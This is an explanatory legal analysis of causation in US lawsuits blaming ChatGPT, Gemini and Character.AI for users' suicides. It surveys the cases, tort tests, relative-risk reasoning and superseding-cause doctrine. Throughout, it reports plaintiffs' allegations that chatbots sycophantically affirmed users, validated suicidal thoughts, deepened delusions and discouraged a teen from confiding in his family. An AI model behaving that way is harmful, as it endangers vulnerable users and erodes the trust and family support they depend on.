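# Proving causation when a conversational AI is blamed for a user's self-harm

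## The lawsuits and what they must prove

Since October 2024, families in the United States have sued chatbot makers over suicides that followed long conversations with the chatbots. People who survived a suicide attempt or a breakdown have also sued. The main defendants are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; and Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets users talk with invented characters. The plaintiffs allege that these products drew vulnerable people into dependence or delusion and then either encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The companies deny liability.

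Causation is the hard part of these cases because parents can prove that a chatbot's messages were appalling and still lose if the jury thinks their child would probably have died anyway. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have decided causation on the evidence in a chatbot case. Judges have so far ruled on which claims may go forward, which court will hear them and which lawyers will lead them.

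### The claims

The suits rest on tort law, the part of civil law that lets an injured person seek compensation from whoever is responsible for the injury. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the legal theories, chiefly strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, as familiar ones in a new setting.

A plaintiff claiming negligence must show that the company owed the user a duty of reasonable care, that it fell short of that care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the law gives damages for that kind of harm. Much of the argument over duty concerns foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable company would have expected this kind of harm to this kind of person. Some plaintiffs try to shorten the argument over reasonable care by arguing that violating a criminal statute is careless in itself, a theory called negligence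 per se. Plaintiffs in four of the first eight ChatGPT cases proposed for joint handling in California do this, all citing the state's crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Even under this theory, a plaintiff must still prove that the violation caused the death.

Strict product liability depends on whether the product was defective, not on whether the company was careful. A design defect is a flaw in a whole product line rather than in a single unit. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court set out two ways to prove one. Plaintiffs can show that the product performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect, as the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* argue about ChatGPT. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, and then the company has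 to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This second route makes a defect easier to prove, but plaintiffs must still prove causation before the burden shifts. They will often want to propose an alternative design, meaning a feasible safer version of the product, because it gives the jury something concrete to compare with what happened.

A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. The plaintiff must show that the company knew or could have known of a risk that ordinary users would not recognise, that it gave no adequate warning, and that the missing warning contributed to the harm. To prove that last element, the plaintiff usually argues that the user, or a parent, would have acted differently after reading a warning. Strict liability traditionally covers products and not services. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's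 *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If OpenAI wins that point, the negligence claims remain.

Wrongful death law mostly determines who may sue. It lets close relatives recover for their own loss if they can prove that negligence, a defect or some other wrong caused the death. A survival action, usually filed with a wrongful death claim, continues the claim that the dead person could have brought. Living users sue in their own names. In July 2026, a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

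### Two kinds of cause, and how sure a jury must be

Each of these claims requires the plaintiff to prove factual cause and legal cause. Something is a factual cause if the harm would not have happened without it, or if the law treats it as having materially contributed to the harm. Legal cause, also called proximate cause, requires a link between the two that is close enough for liability to be fair.

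Lawyers in drug and chemical cases also separate general causation (whether a product can cause this kind of harm in people at all) from specific causation (whether it caused this particular person's harm). The chatbot plaintiffs have already asserted general causation. In a petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), their lawyers wrote that ChatGPT and similar chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", citing journal articles in footnotes. The petition is an advocate's document, and no judge has tested the claim. If a court accepted it, each family would still have to prove specific causation for its own son or daughter.

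The standard of proof is "more likely than not". A juror who puts the chance that the chatbot was a factual cause at 55 per cent should find for the family on that point, but at 45 per cent should find for the company. If the jury agrees on a finding for the company, the family gets nothing, rather than 45 per cent of its damages. Comparative fault, which divides responsibility by percentage among everyone at fault, applies only after the plaintiff has proved causation. English civil courts use the same standard, called the "balance of probabilities". German law is formally stricter, since the judge must be fully convinced, though not beyond all possible doubt.

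### From complaint to verdict

A headline saying that a judge has "allowed" a lawsuit usually refers to the earliest stage, when the company moves to dismiss the complaint or, in California state court, files a demurrer. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. The ruling can therefore leave the facts undecided, as it did in the California case *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (McLaughlin, 2023). The plaintiffs alleged that the Uber app is a product. The judge took the allegation as true, let the strict liability claim proceed, and left whether they had any evidence for it to be decided at summary judgment or trial.

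Next comes discovery, when each side can demand documents, data and sworn testimony from the other. In a chatbot case, the family will want the conversation log (the stored messages, with times and technical details), the company's safety tests and its internal emails. The company will want medical records, school records and the contents of the user's phone. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, arguing that no reasonable jury could find for its opponent on the evidence. Any remaining claims go to trial, usually before a jury. In a California state court, nine of twelve jurors can reach a civil verdict, while a federal jury must normally be unanimous.

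Before trial, and often before summary judgment, the judge also decides which experts the jury may hear. Federal judges have done this since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), California's Supreme Court gave state judges a similar duty to exclude speculative expert opinion. A family will probably need a psychiatrist to connect the chatbot with the death, and perhaps an epidemiologist and a software engineer as well. If the judge excludes the family's only expert on a causal link that jurors cannot judge from common experience, the company has a strong argument for summary judgment.

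### What produces a chatbot's reply

The alleged cause of harm in these suits is a series of replies, each of which depends on several things. A language model is a program that calculates probabilities for the next word or word fragment in a text; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The model version matters because companies replace and retrain their models while the product keeps its name. The model's input normally includes system instructions, which the company writes and the user does not see, and the earlier messages in the conversation, up to some limit. If the product has a memory feature, the input may also include notes from past conversations. Safety filters, often separate programs, can check the user's message or the draft reply and block it, replace it or add a crisis hotline number. Because the software usually draws among the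 likely next words at random, the same message can get a different reply a minute later.

A plaintiff who blames "the design" therefore has to say which part of it was defective. The California petitioners name a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy (the tendency to mirror and affirm whatever the user feels), a push to keep conversations going, and round-the-clock availability. Each would require a different safer design. A jury might easily imagine ChatGPT without stored memory but find it much harder to say how a less sycophantic model would have answered a particular message.

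### The cases so far

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first wrongful death suit against an AI company over a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. On May 21, 2025, a federal court in Florida dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the others proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed in principle to settle several families' suits, and the filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). *Garcia* ended before the court reached the merits, as an article on Mondaq points out, so the best-known ruling in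 the field rests on assumed facts.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. According to a summary by their law firm, Edelson (2026), they allege that GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, fostered psychological dependence in him, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and the two sides interpret his conversation log very differently.

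Seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California courts on November 6, 2025. Four of the suits concerned suicides, and all seven plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings, as Fortune (2025) reported. Eight days later, their lawyers asked for a single judge to manage the seven suits together with *Raine*. OpenAI supported the request, but Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in a later case, opposed it.

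Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on February 3, 2026, and the group became the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. His written order lists 12 cases, though Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), published a day earlier, counted 13. In a footnote, Murphy left out another suit, *Knowlton v. OpenAI*, because the court had no sign that the plaintiffs had given proper notice of it, but he left them free to raise it again later. He also stayed all 12 cases and barred further challenges to the pleadings until a coordination judge took over.

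That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs on August 4, 2026, with four co-lead counsel and a six-member steering committee, in litigation that now targets Microsoft as well as OpenAI, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December 1 the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, filed one of the newest. No ruling on causation, trial date or verdict has been reported. The plaintiffs share a judge and much of the discovery, but each keeps a separate case, unlike in a class action.

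The deaths of a mother and son have led to one suit in state court and another in federal court. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after months of conversation with ChatGPT. First County Bank, acting for the mother's estate, sued in state court, and its case is among the coordinated ones. Emily Lyons, who administers the son's estate, sued in federal court in December 2025. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause *Lyons v. OpenAI* in favour of the state case. On April 13, 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused, deciding only that the federal case need not wait for the state one. Lyons's law firm, Hagens Berman, lists the order as "Motion to Dismiss Denied" on its case page, *Lyons v. Open AI Foundation*, and a reader could easily take that label for a ruling on the strength of the claims. The suit has since passed to Judge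 William Orrick.

Seeborg's reasoning is still of some use on proof. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as writing that whether GPT-4o encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused the son's suicide. One set of conversations can therefore require two separate findings of specific causation. Lyons also faces a difficulty that many of these plaintiffs share. She alleges that the deaths would not have happened without Soelberg's relationship with ChatGPT, but her own lawyers say his mental health began to decline in 2018, a decline that included suicidal acts.

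In *Gavalas v. Google*, filed in federal court in California on March 4, 2026, Joel Gavalas alleges that two months of conversation with Gemini drew his son Jonathan into imagined violent missions and then suicide. Google replied that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. In May Google moved to dismiss, arguing that the claims are framed as being about design but are really about what the chatbot wrote, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). No ruling on that motion has been reported.

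State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and on October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge in the October complaints as false claims of safety, particularly claims made to parents. California's attorney general followed in November with a suit that also accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The states have less to prove on causation, because a state can generally win penalties for deceptive marketing without proving that the product caused any particular death. A victory for the attorneys general might therefore reveal much about what OpenAI knew, but each family would still have to prove causation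 in its own case.

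## Would the harm have happened anyway? The tests for factual cause

A jury deciding whether a chatbot caused a death has to consider whether the person would have died anyway if the company had acted properly. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and it is the law's basic test of factual cause. Jurors may learn from the conversation log that a young man talked to ChatGPT every night for months before he killed himself, but they cannot learn from it what he would have done if OpenAI had acted properly.

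Section 26 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* sets out the test. The Restatement is a scholarly summary of American injury law that influences many courts but doesn't bind them. Under the test, the defendant's conduct need not be the only cause. Severe depression, a broken relationship and a chatbot's reply can all be factual causes of one death if the person would have lived had any one of them been missing. Proving that the user had other troubles therefore does little for a company's defense unless those troubles look sufficient by themselves to have caused the death.

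### California's substantial-factor test

Most of the ChatGPT suits are in California state court, where the jury instruction is worded differently. Under the Judicial Council of California's model instruction, *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor, meaning that a reasonable person would consider it to have contributed to the harm and that its contribution was more than remote or trivial. An optional last sentence adds the but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

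Without that optional sentence, jurors might find for a family because ChatGPT plainly contributed to a boy's despair, and never ask whether he would have died regardless. OpenAI will want the judge to read the sentence to the jury, and it has a good precedent in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). General Motors argued that the crash was violent enough to break the driver's ankles whether or not her car was defective. California's Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have instructed the jury on that theory, but it let the verdict for the driver stand because the error had probably not changed the result.

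The word "substantial" protects a company less than it suggests. The Judicial Council quotes decisions under which even a very minor force counts as substantial if it actually caused harm, and only an "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" contribution does not. But if the probabilities for and against causation are evenly balanced, the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant.

California settled on this test in a case about a drowned boy. Damechie Mitchell, aged 12, could not swim. A friend's family took him to a lake, where the friend, aged 14, pushed him into deep water on a paddleboard, rocked it until it tipped over, and was slow to call for help. The jury found the family negligent but decided that the negligence had not caused the death. The defence lawyer had repeatedly stressed that Damechie could not swim. That was one cause of his death, but another was that the defendants had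 put him where being unable to swim was fatal. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (Lucas, 1991), the California Supreme Court held that the old jury instruction, which used the phrase "proximate cause", had probably misled the jurors into focusing on the cause closest in time to the death. In one experiment, 23 per cent of people misunderstood the phrase, and some took it to mean "approximate cause".

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* cites *Mitchell* as the test for the negligence claims, and a family could easily compare a user's depression to the boy's inability to swim. The argument would find support in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), under which a negligent defendant cannot escape responsibility just because some other "person, condition, or event" was also a substantial factor. But the analogy is imperfect, because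 a boy who cannot swim is safe on the shore, whereas depression can lead to suicide without a chatbot. OpenAI can therefore accept *Mitchell* and still argue that its user would have died anyway.

### When each of several causes would have been enough

The but-for test gives an absurd answer when two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, reach it together. Neither is a but-for cause, because the other would have burned the house down anyway. Section 27 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook reprints, avoids this result by treating each act as a factual cause if it alone would have caused the harm at the same time. Sebok (2024) explains that the section applies even if one of the two causes was innocent, so a user's illness could in principle be one of them.

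Few families will want to rely on the exception for multiple sufficient causes. They would have to argue that the user's illness would have killed him that same night anyway, which is the company's defense, and then ask for damages. In California they would also have to show that the two causes operated independently of each other, which is not true of a chatbot that deepened the user's depression.

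*Major v. R.J. Reynolds* (2017), a suit over carcinogens in cigarettes, may be more useful to plaintiffs. Suppose a man killed himself after a severe depression, a humiliating break-up and encouragement from a chatbot, and any two of the three would have led him to do it. If any one were removed, the other two would still have been enough, so none of them is a but-for cause. The appeals court in *Major* treated such combinations as multiple sufficient causes and upheld the trial judge's refusal to read the jury the but-for sentence. OpenAI would presumably reply that nobody can say which combinations would have been enough for a particular man.

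Outside California, families may be unable to rely on the substantial-factor wording. The Restatement (Third) dropped it, and Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court in Massachusetts then chose the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes. The choice between the two tests matters less than the dispute over it suggests. Even Lucas, who preferred the substantial-factor wording, quoted a leading treatise as saying that they give the same answer in the great majority of cases.

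British courts have their own exception. In *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956), the House of Lords held an employer liable for a worker's lung disease. The employer was not at fault for some of the dust he had breathed, but the court found it sufficient that the rest had materially contributed to the disease. Judges have since argued about how far this exception extends beyond diseases that worsen with each dose, so it is uncertain whether it would apply to a suicide.

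### A user who was already suicidal

A defendant takes the victim as found. Lawyers know this as the eggshell-skull rule, after an imagined plaintiff whose thin skull breaks under a tap that would only have bruised anyone else. Whoever gave the tap must pay for the broken skull. OpenAI therefore has no defence in the bare fact that the same messages would have left most teenagers unharmed. Nor does an illness reduce the company's share of the blame. Under the American Law Institute's draft, a natural condition or a genetic trait has no effect on how responsibility is divided, because only wrongful causes count. (Suicide is also the user's own act, which raises a separate question about legal cause.)

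Even under the eggshell-skull rule, the family must still prove that the chatbot's messages caused the death. The same psychiatric history that makes the messages more dangerous also makes it more likely that the user would have died without them. The family will therefore use the history to explain why the messages had such an effect, while the company will use it to explain the death.

Everyone dies eventually, so "the same harm" has to mean a death at about the same time. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, notes that courts count an event as caused if it would otherwise have happened later. Suppose a psychiatrist estimates that a man had a 70 per cent chance of dying by suicide within ten years, whatever any chatbot wrote to him. That estimate does not defeat his family's claim, because he might still have had years to live. But the family still has to show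 that the chatbot was probably why he died that week rather than later.

Whether a defendant only hastened a harm affects the damages more than the finding of cause. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter in a handbook for federal judges, point out that a defendant who brings forward a harm that was coming anyway does not owe the same damages as one who causes a new harm. If the jury decides that a chatbot shortened someone's life by a few months, the family could win on causation and recover rather little for the lost time.

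### From defect to reply, and from reply to death

The company's fault, not simply its product, must have made the difference. In the notes to CACI 430, "conduct" means the careless act or the defect on which the claim rests. The Judicial Council contrasts this with an alarm clock that fails to ring, so that a driver reaches the scene of an accident at the wrong moment. The clock's failure is one of the events that led to the accident, but it is not the basis of anyone's liability.

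A family must therefore prove that the defect caused the harmful reply, or caused the chatbot not to intervene when a sound design would have. The family must also prove that the reply or the failure to intervene contributed to the suicide.

Proving that the user would be alive if ChatGPT had never existed does not by itself establish either link, because it compares the real world with the wrong alternative. Höfler makes the same point about drug trials, where comparing a drug with a placebo measures a different effect from comparing it with an older drug. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) uses two comparisons to define harm from a chatbot, one with a world without the AI companion and one with a world in which it has a more responsible design. A design-defect claim requires the second comparison. If a well-designed chatbot would have written much the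 same thing, or would have written something different but the user would have reacted in the same way, the defect was not a factual cause, even if ChatGPT was deeply involved.

Suppose a family proves that ChatGPT's memory feature was defective because it stored a boy's worst thoughts and kept returning to them. If the messages that seem to have mattered came from a conversation with the memory switched off, the family has shown that the product was defective and that it was involved, but has not connected the defect to the harm. It would need to identify a different defect, such as sycophancy, and a safer design that corrects it.

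If Gemini repeatedly referred Jonathan Gavalas to a crisis hotline, as Google says, a claim that it should have mentioned one fails. His family could still claim that Gemini should have ended the conversation, but they would have to show that ending it would probably have kept him alive. A mere chance of rescue is not enough in California. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), an appeals court rejected a wrongful death claim over a late cancer diagnosis because the patient would probably have died even if diagnosed promptly.

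Two causal links can each be probable even though the chance that both hold is below 50 per cent. Suppose the jurors think there is an 80 per cent chance that a less sycophantic model would not have sent a particular reply, and a 60 per cent chance that the user would have lived if it had not. The chance that both are true is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent, so on those figures the family should lose. Jurors rarely multiply, and the instruction does not ask them to, but a defence lawyer can make the point without arithmetic. The family's best answer is usually that the defect affected hundreds of replies, so the case does not depend on any single message. Engineers can test the first link by rerunning the conversation on an altered system, but there is no such test for whether the user would have lived.

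### Whether a warning would have changed anything

A failure-to-warn claim depends on a longer chain of steps, most of them human decisions: the company should have given a warning, someone would have read it, that person would have acted differently, and the user would then have lived. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation* notes that it can be difficult to prove whether an adequate warning would have prevented the harm.

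A warning seems more likely to have changed a parent's behaviour than an adult user's. An adult who already relied on ChatGPT for comfort might well have clicked past a notice about emotional dependence, as people do with most notices. A mother can testify that she would have taken the app off her son's phone if OpenAI had told her that long conversations could weaken its safeguards, and jurors may well believe her. The company will answer that she is speaking with hindsight, that her son could have used another device, or that she knew about earlier warning signs and did not act on them. If he used the app in secret, she would not have seen a notice on his screen, and her lawyers would have to argue that OpenAI should have warned parents directly.

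Some states make causation easier to prove by presuming that people would have heeded an adequate warning unless the company proves otherwise. California has not adopted that presumption, but its Supreme Court eased the burden for patients in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case about electroconvulsive therapy. A patient can prove causation by showing that her doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment. It is unclear whether a court would apply the prudent-person standard to a distressed teenager using a chatbot, and the standard might suit the parents' decisions better than the child's.

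### Turning a group's risk into one person's odds

Since no one can observe what a dead person would otherwise have done, lawyers in drug and chemical cases often borrow a probability from studies of groups. They begin with relative risk (RR), the rate of harm among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable unexposed people. Take some invented figures. Of 100,000 people who do not use a chatbot, 10 die by suicide in a year; of 100,000 otherwise similar people who do, 15 die. The relative risk is 1.5. Ten of the 15 deaths would have been expected anyway and five are extra, so if nothing distinguishes one death from another, the chance that the chatbot caused any particular one is 5 in 15, or 33 per cent. The general formula is:

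probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

If 30 users died when 10 would have died anyway, the relative risk would be 3. Twenty of the 30 deaths would be extra, so the probability that the AI caused any given death would be 67 per cent. At a relative risk of exactly 2, the probability is 50 per cent. A civil plaintiff needs more than that, so some courts look for a risk that has more than doubled. *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), a post on the defence lawyer's blog Tortini, quotes Judge Jack Weinstein as saying that an agency may ban a substance on a low probability that it does harm, but a court must insist on more than 50 per cent.

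The formula works only if the exposure caused the extra deaths. Green and colleagues describe an imaginary study in which drinkers get emphysema at twice the rate of non-drinkers, but only because more of them smoke. Drinking makes no difference when smokers and non-smokers are studied separately. Depression could distort a study of chatbot users in the same way if depressed people are more likely to confide in a chatbot.

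Even a sound relative risk can understate causation when an exposure hastens events. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* (Morfeld, 2004) shows this with an example of two exposed people, A and B, and their unexposed twins. A dies early in the study, and A's twin dies later but before the study ends. B and B's twin both survive. There is one death in each group, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of causation of zero, although the exposure certainly brought A's death forward. Similarly, if a chatbot caused a suicide to happen in March instead of November of the same year, a study that only counted deaths per year would not detect the effect.

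Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that epidemiologists can calculate relative risk within specific periods after exposure begins. That would work in the four-person example. If the study period ended before A's twin died, the exposed group would have one death and the unexposed group none. It would be harder with real suicides, because short periods contain few deaths, and a study that counts by the month still won't detect that a death came a week early.

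Help for some users can hide harm to others in the same way. Green and colleagues note that the formula assumes the exposure protects no one in the study. Suppose ten people in a group would die by suicide without a chatbot. The chatbot talks four of them out of it but leads four others, who would have lived, to suicide. Ten people still die, so the relative risk is 1, yet the chatbot caused four of the deaths. For reasons like these, *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean smoking case, treats the formula's result as a lower bound. On that view, a relative risk below 2 does not by itself show whether causation is more likely than not.

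A relative risk is also an average. A figure of 1.5 could mean that everyone's risk rose by half or, in an example that Green and colleagues quote, that the risk rose fivefold for a tenth of the people and by only 10 per cent for everyone else. In that example, the formula gives a probability of causation of 80 per cent for someone in the small group and 9 per cent for someone in the large one, so the 33 per cent calculated from the average is wrong for both. *Differential Etiology*, by Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, describes the mismatch between group studies, which search for the effects of causes, and a trial, which is about one individual. A family will naturally say that its son belonged to the small group, but it needs some evidence of what distinguishes that group.

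Combined causes also distort the figures. Smoking alone multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 10, and asbestos alone multiplies it by about 5, but together they multiply it by 50 or 60, so neither separate figure gives the right odds for an asbestos worker who smokes. If a chatbot is especially dangerous to people with psychosis, a relative risk measured in the general population will mislead a jury about a psychotic user.

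Some courts require at least a doubled risk, while others accept a smaller increase when there is further evidence. The American Law Institute sides with the second group and calls any fixed threshold "usually inappropriate". In its view, a smaller increase may be enough in one case and a larger one may fall short in another, depending on how closely the plaintiff resembles the people studied and which other causes the evidence rules out. Ruling out causes can raise the probability of causation considerably. In the earlier example of 15 deaths at a relative risk of 1.5, suppose that six of the ten expected deaths came from causes that a particular user did not have. Four expected deaths and five extra ones remain, so the probability rises from 33 to 56 per cent. Many of the chatbot plaintiffs will struggle to rule out other causes, because their relatives had several of the known ones.

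Judges still work with much the same guidance. The handbook's fourth edition came out on December 31, 2025, according to Dechert, and Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026) finds that the new edition's epidemiology chapter keeps much of the third's material.

A family may never need the formula, because most courts do not insist on such research. One reason is that studies take years, and the American Law Institute observes that some plaintiffs must go to court long before the research exists. Courts are less flexible when a substantial body of research suggests that the product does not cause the harm. Several large, careful studies that found no increase in suicide among chatbot users could therefore hurt a family's case more than having no studies at all.

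## Does the user's own act end the company's liability?

A family that has proved factual cause must still prove legal cause. The company can argue that, however bad the chatbot's messages were, the user alone carried out the suicide, which makes it a superseding cause, meaning a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. For about a century American courts accepted that argument in nearly every suicide case. Many now leave the question to the jury, but the outcome still depends on the state. In 2026 the supreme courts of Washington and Alabama reached opposite results in cases against sellers of the same lethal product.

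### The old rule and the exception for insanity

The leading early case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881). A train collision in Virginia left a passenger "disordered in mind and body", and about eight months later he killed himself. The justices held that his own act was the proximate cause of his death, so his estate could recover nothing from the railway. They wrote that his suicide was "not the result naturally and reasonably to be expected" from his injury, a passage the Fifth Circuit quoted in *Hailes Curator v. Texas P. Ry. Co* (1894).

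That reasoning is about foreseeability. Later courts relied more on the idea that suicide is a free choice for which only the person who makes it is responsible. A family can answer the foreseeability argument by proving what the company knew about its users, but to answer the free-choice argument it has to prove something about the user's state of mind.

A family could lose under this rule even when factual cause was clear. In *Daniels v. New York, New Haven, & Hartford Railroad* (1903), the Massachusetts court accepted that a jury could find that a collision had caused a man's mental condition, and that he probably would not have killed himself without that condition. The court then asked whether the collision had actively caused his death or had only made it possible for another cause to do so.

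Courts made an exception for people whom the defendant had driven insane. The usual statement of it is Section 455 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), under which a defendant who negligently causes someone's delirium or insanity is also liable for the harm that person does to himself, if the person did not understand what he was doing or could not resist an impulse that the insanity produced. An illness that began before the user first opened the app does not meet this test unless the chatbot made it much worse.

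California's version comes from *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A widow and her children alleged that the defendants had deliberately threatened and humiliated her husband until he killed himself. The appeals court held that a defendant who means to cause serious distress is liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the victim could have stopped himself. For a defendant who was only negligent, the court kept the old rule that the family must prove an uncontrollable impulse, because a person who understands the act and can refrain from it breaks the chain of causation.

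*Tate* is a problem for the ChatGPT plaintiffs because they mostly allege carelessness and bad design. If a judge applies the negligence half of the decision, they'll need a psychiatrist to testify that the user could not control himself, and the conversation log may weaken that testimony. Messages about suicide spread over several weeks are good evidence that the chatbot was involved, but they can also look like deliberation. The exception fits delusion better than depression, so it may help Joel Gavalas, who alleges that Gemini drew his son into imagined missions, more than it helps the parents of a depressed teenager.

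### Custody and other special relationships

A hospital that carelessly leaves a suicidal patient unwatched cannot escape liability by arguing that the patient's own act caused the death, since preventing that act was the hospital's job. The same goes for jails. Outside such settings, courts have been reluctant to hold anyone responsible for failing to prevent another adult's suicide.

The California Supreme Court held in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty to refer a suicidal person to a psychiatrist, and that knowing about a danger does not by itself create a special relationship. Kenneth Nally, aged 24, killed himself after pastors at his church had counselled him. His parents argued that the pastors, who knew he had attempted suicide before, should have referred him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is at most in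 the pastors' position, because a user can close the app at any time and the company has no control over where he goes or what he does.

The families argue that *Nally* was about failing to help, whereas they allege that the chatbot made things worse. California law treats the two kinds of claim differently. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the state's Supreme Court explained that people generally owe a duty of care when their own conduct creates a risk, but have to protect others from a danger they did not create only if there is a special relationship or something like it. So a complaint that ChatGPT encouraged a boy to die is stronger than a complaint that nobody at OpenAI called his mother. Many of the suits make both kinds of complaint about the same conversation, and a judge might let one go to the jury without the other.

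### Was suicide the risk that made the conduct wrongful?

The American Law Institute's newer Restatement mostly replaces the question of whether the suicide was voluntary. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone's improper conduct, including the victim's. Under section 34, when an independent act also contributed to the harm, the defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful.

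Suppose ChatGPT gives a man careless tax advice and he kills himself over the bill. The advice was careless because it might cost him money, so under section 34 the company is probably not liable for his suicide. But suppose the company was careless in training a chatbot to agree with users who say they should die. Suicide is then exactly the risk that made the training careless, so it would be odd for the suicide to end the company's liability.

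This test favours the families, but how much depends on which defect they prove. It is harder to apply to the claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking, because the obvious risks of such a design are wasted time and loneliness. To show that suicide was also among the risks, the families would need evidence that a reasonable company would have expected dependence on a chatbot to become dangerous for some users.

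British judges reached a similar position in *Corr v. IBC Vehicles* (2008). A factory worker became severely depressed because of an accident for which his employer was responsible, and he killed himself about six years later. The House of Lords held the employer liable for the death, although the man had understood what he was doing. The depression was the employer's fault and led to the suicide, so the Lords did not think it unfair to make the employer pay.

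### *Scott v. Amazon*

The most important recent American decision is the Washington Supreme Court's *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc.*, decided on February 19, 2026. Four people aged 17 to 27 died using a product they bought on Amazon. Their families allege that the product has no household use and that Amazon had known since 2018 that people were buying it for suicide. They also allege that Amazon's recommendation software steered buyers towards related items, and that Amazon deleted reviews in which bereaved relatives warned other customers.

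A state appeals court had thrown out the suits in 2024. According to Dechert's summary at the time, the court relied on the absence of any general duty to protect people from harming themselves and on a precedent, *Arsnow v. Red Top Cab Co.* (1930). In that case, Harvey Arsnow killed himself after a taxi badly injured him, and his widow lost because she could not prove delirium, frenzy or an uncontrollable impulse.

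The Washington Supreme Court reversed. It held that suicide is not, as a matter of law, a superseding cause that defeats these claims, and that a jury must decide whether suicide was a foreseeable result of selling the product. The majority distinguished *Arsnow* rather than overruling it, relying on *Hunt v. King County* (1971), in which a hospital was careless with a patient it already knew was suicidal. The taxi driver in *Arsnow* had no reason to expect a suicide, but Amazon, on the facts alleged, had ample reason to expect one. This distinction helps the chatbot plaintiffs because a company's prior knowledge can take a case outside the old rule even where that rule survives.

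Three justices went further in concurring opinions. The first argued that a jury could find Amazon's conduct reckless or even intentional if its software really did market the means of suicide to vulnerable people. A finding of intent could matter a good deal in California, given *Tate*. Justice Mungia would have abolished the suicide rule altogether. He reasoned that a person who sees no other way to end unbearable pain acts under duress, like a prisoner who signs a confession to stop electric shocks, and that the law treats neither decision as voluntary. The third justice agreed that the old rule should go but objected to replacing it with another blanket rule. In that justice's view, a jury has to decide in each case whether the suicide was a superseding cause.

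That last position seems the most defensible. Mungia may well be right about most suicides, but the two sides should have to prove in each case whether the user acted voluntarily, and a rule that no suicide is ever voluntary would decide that in advance.

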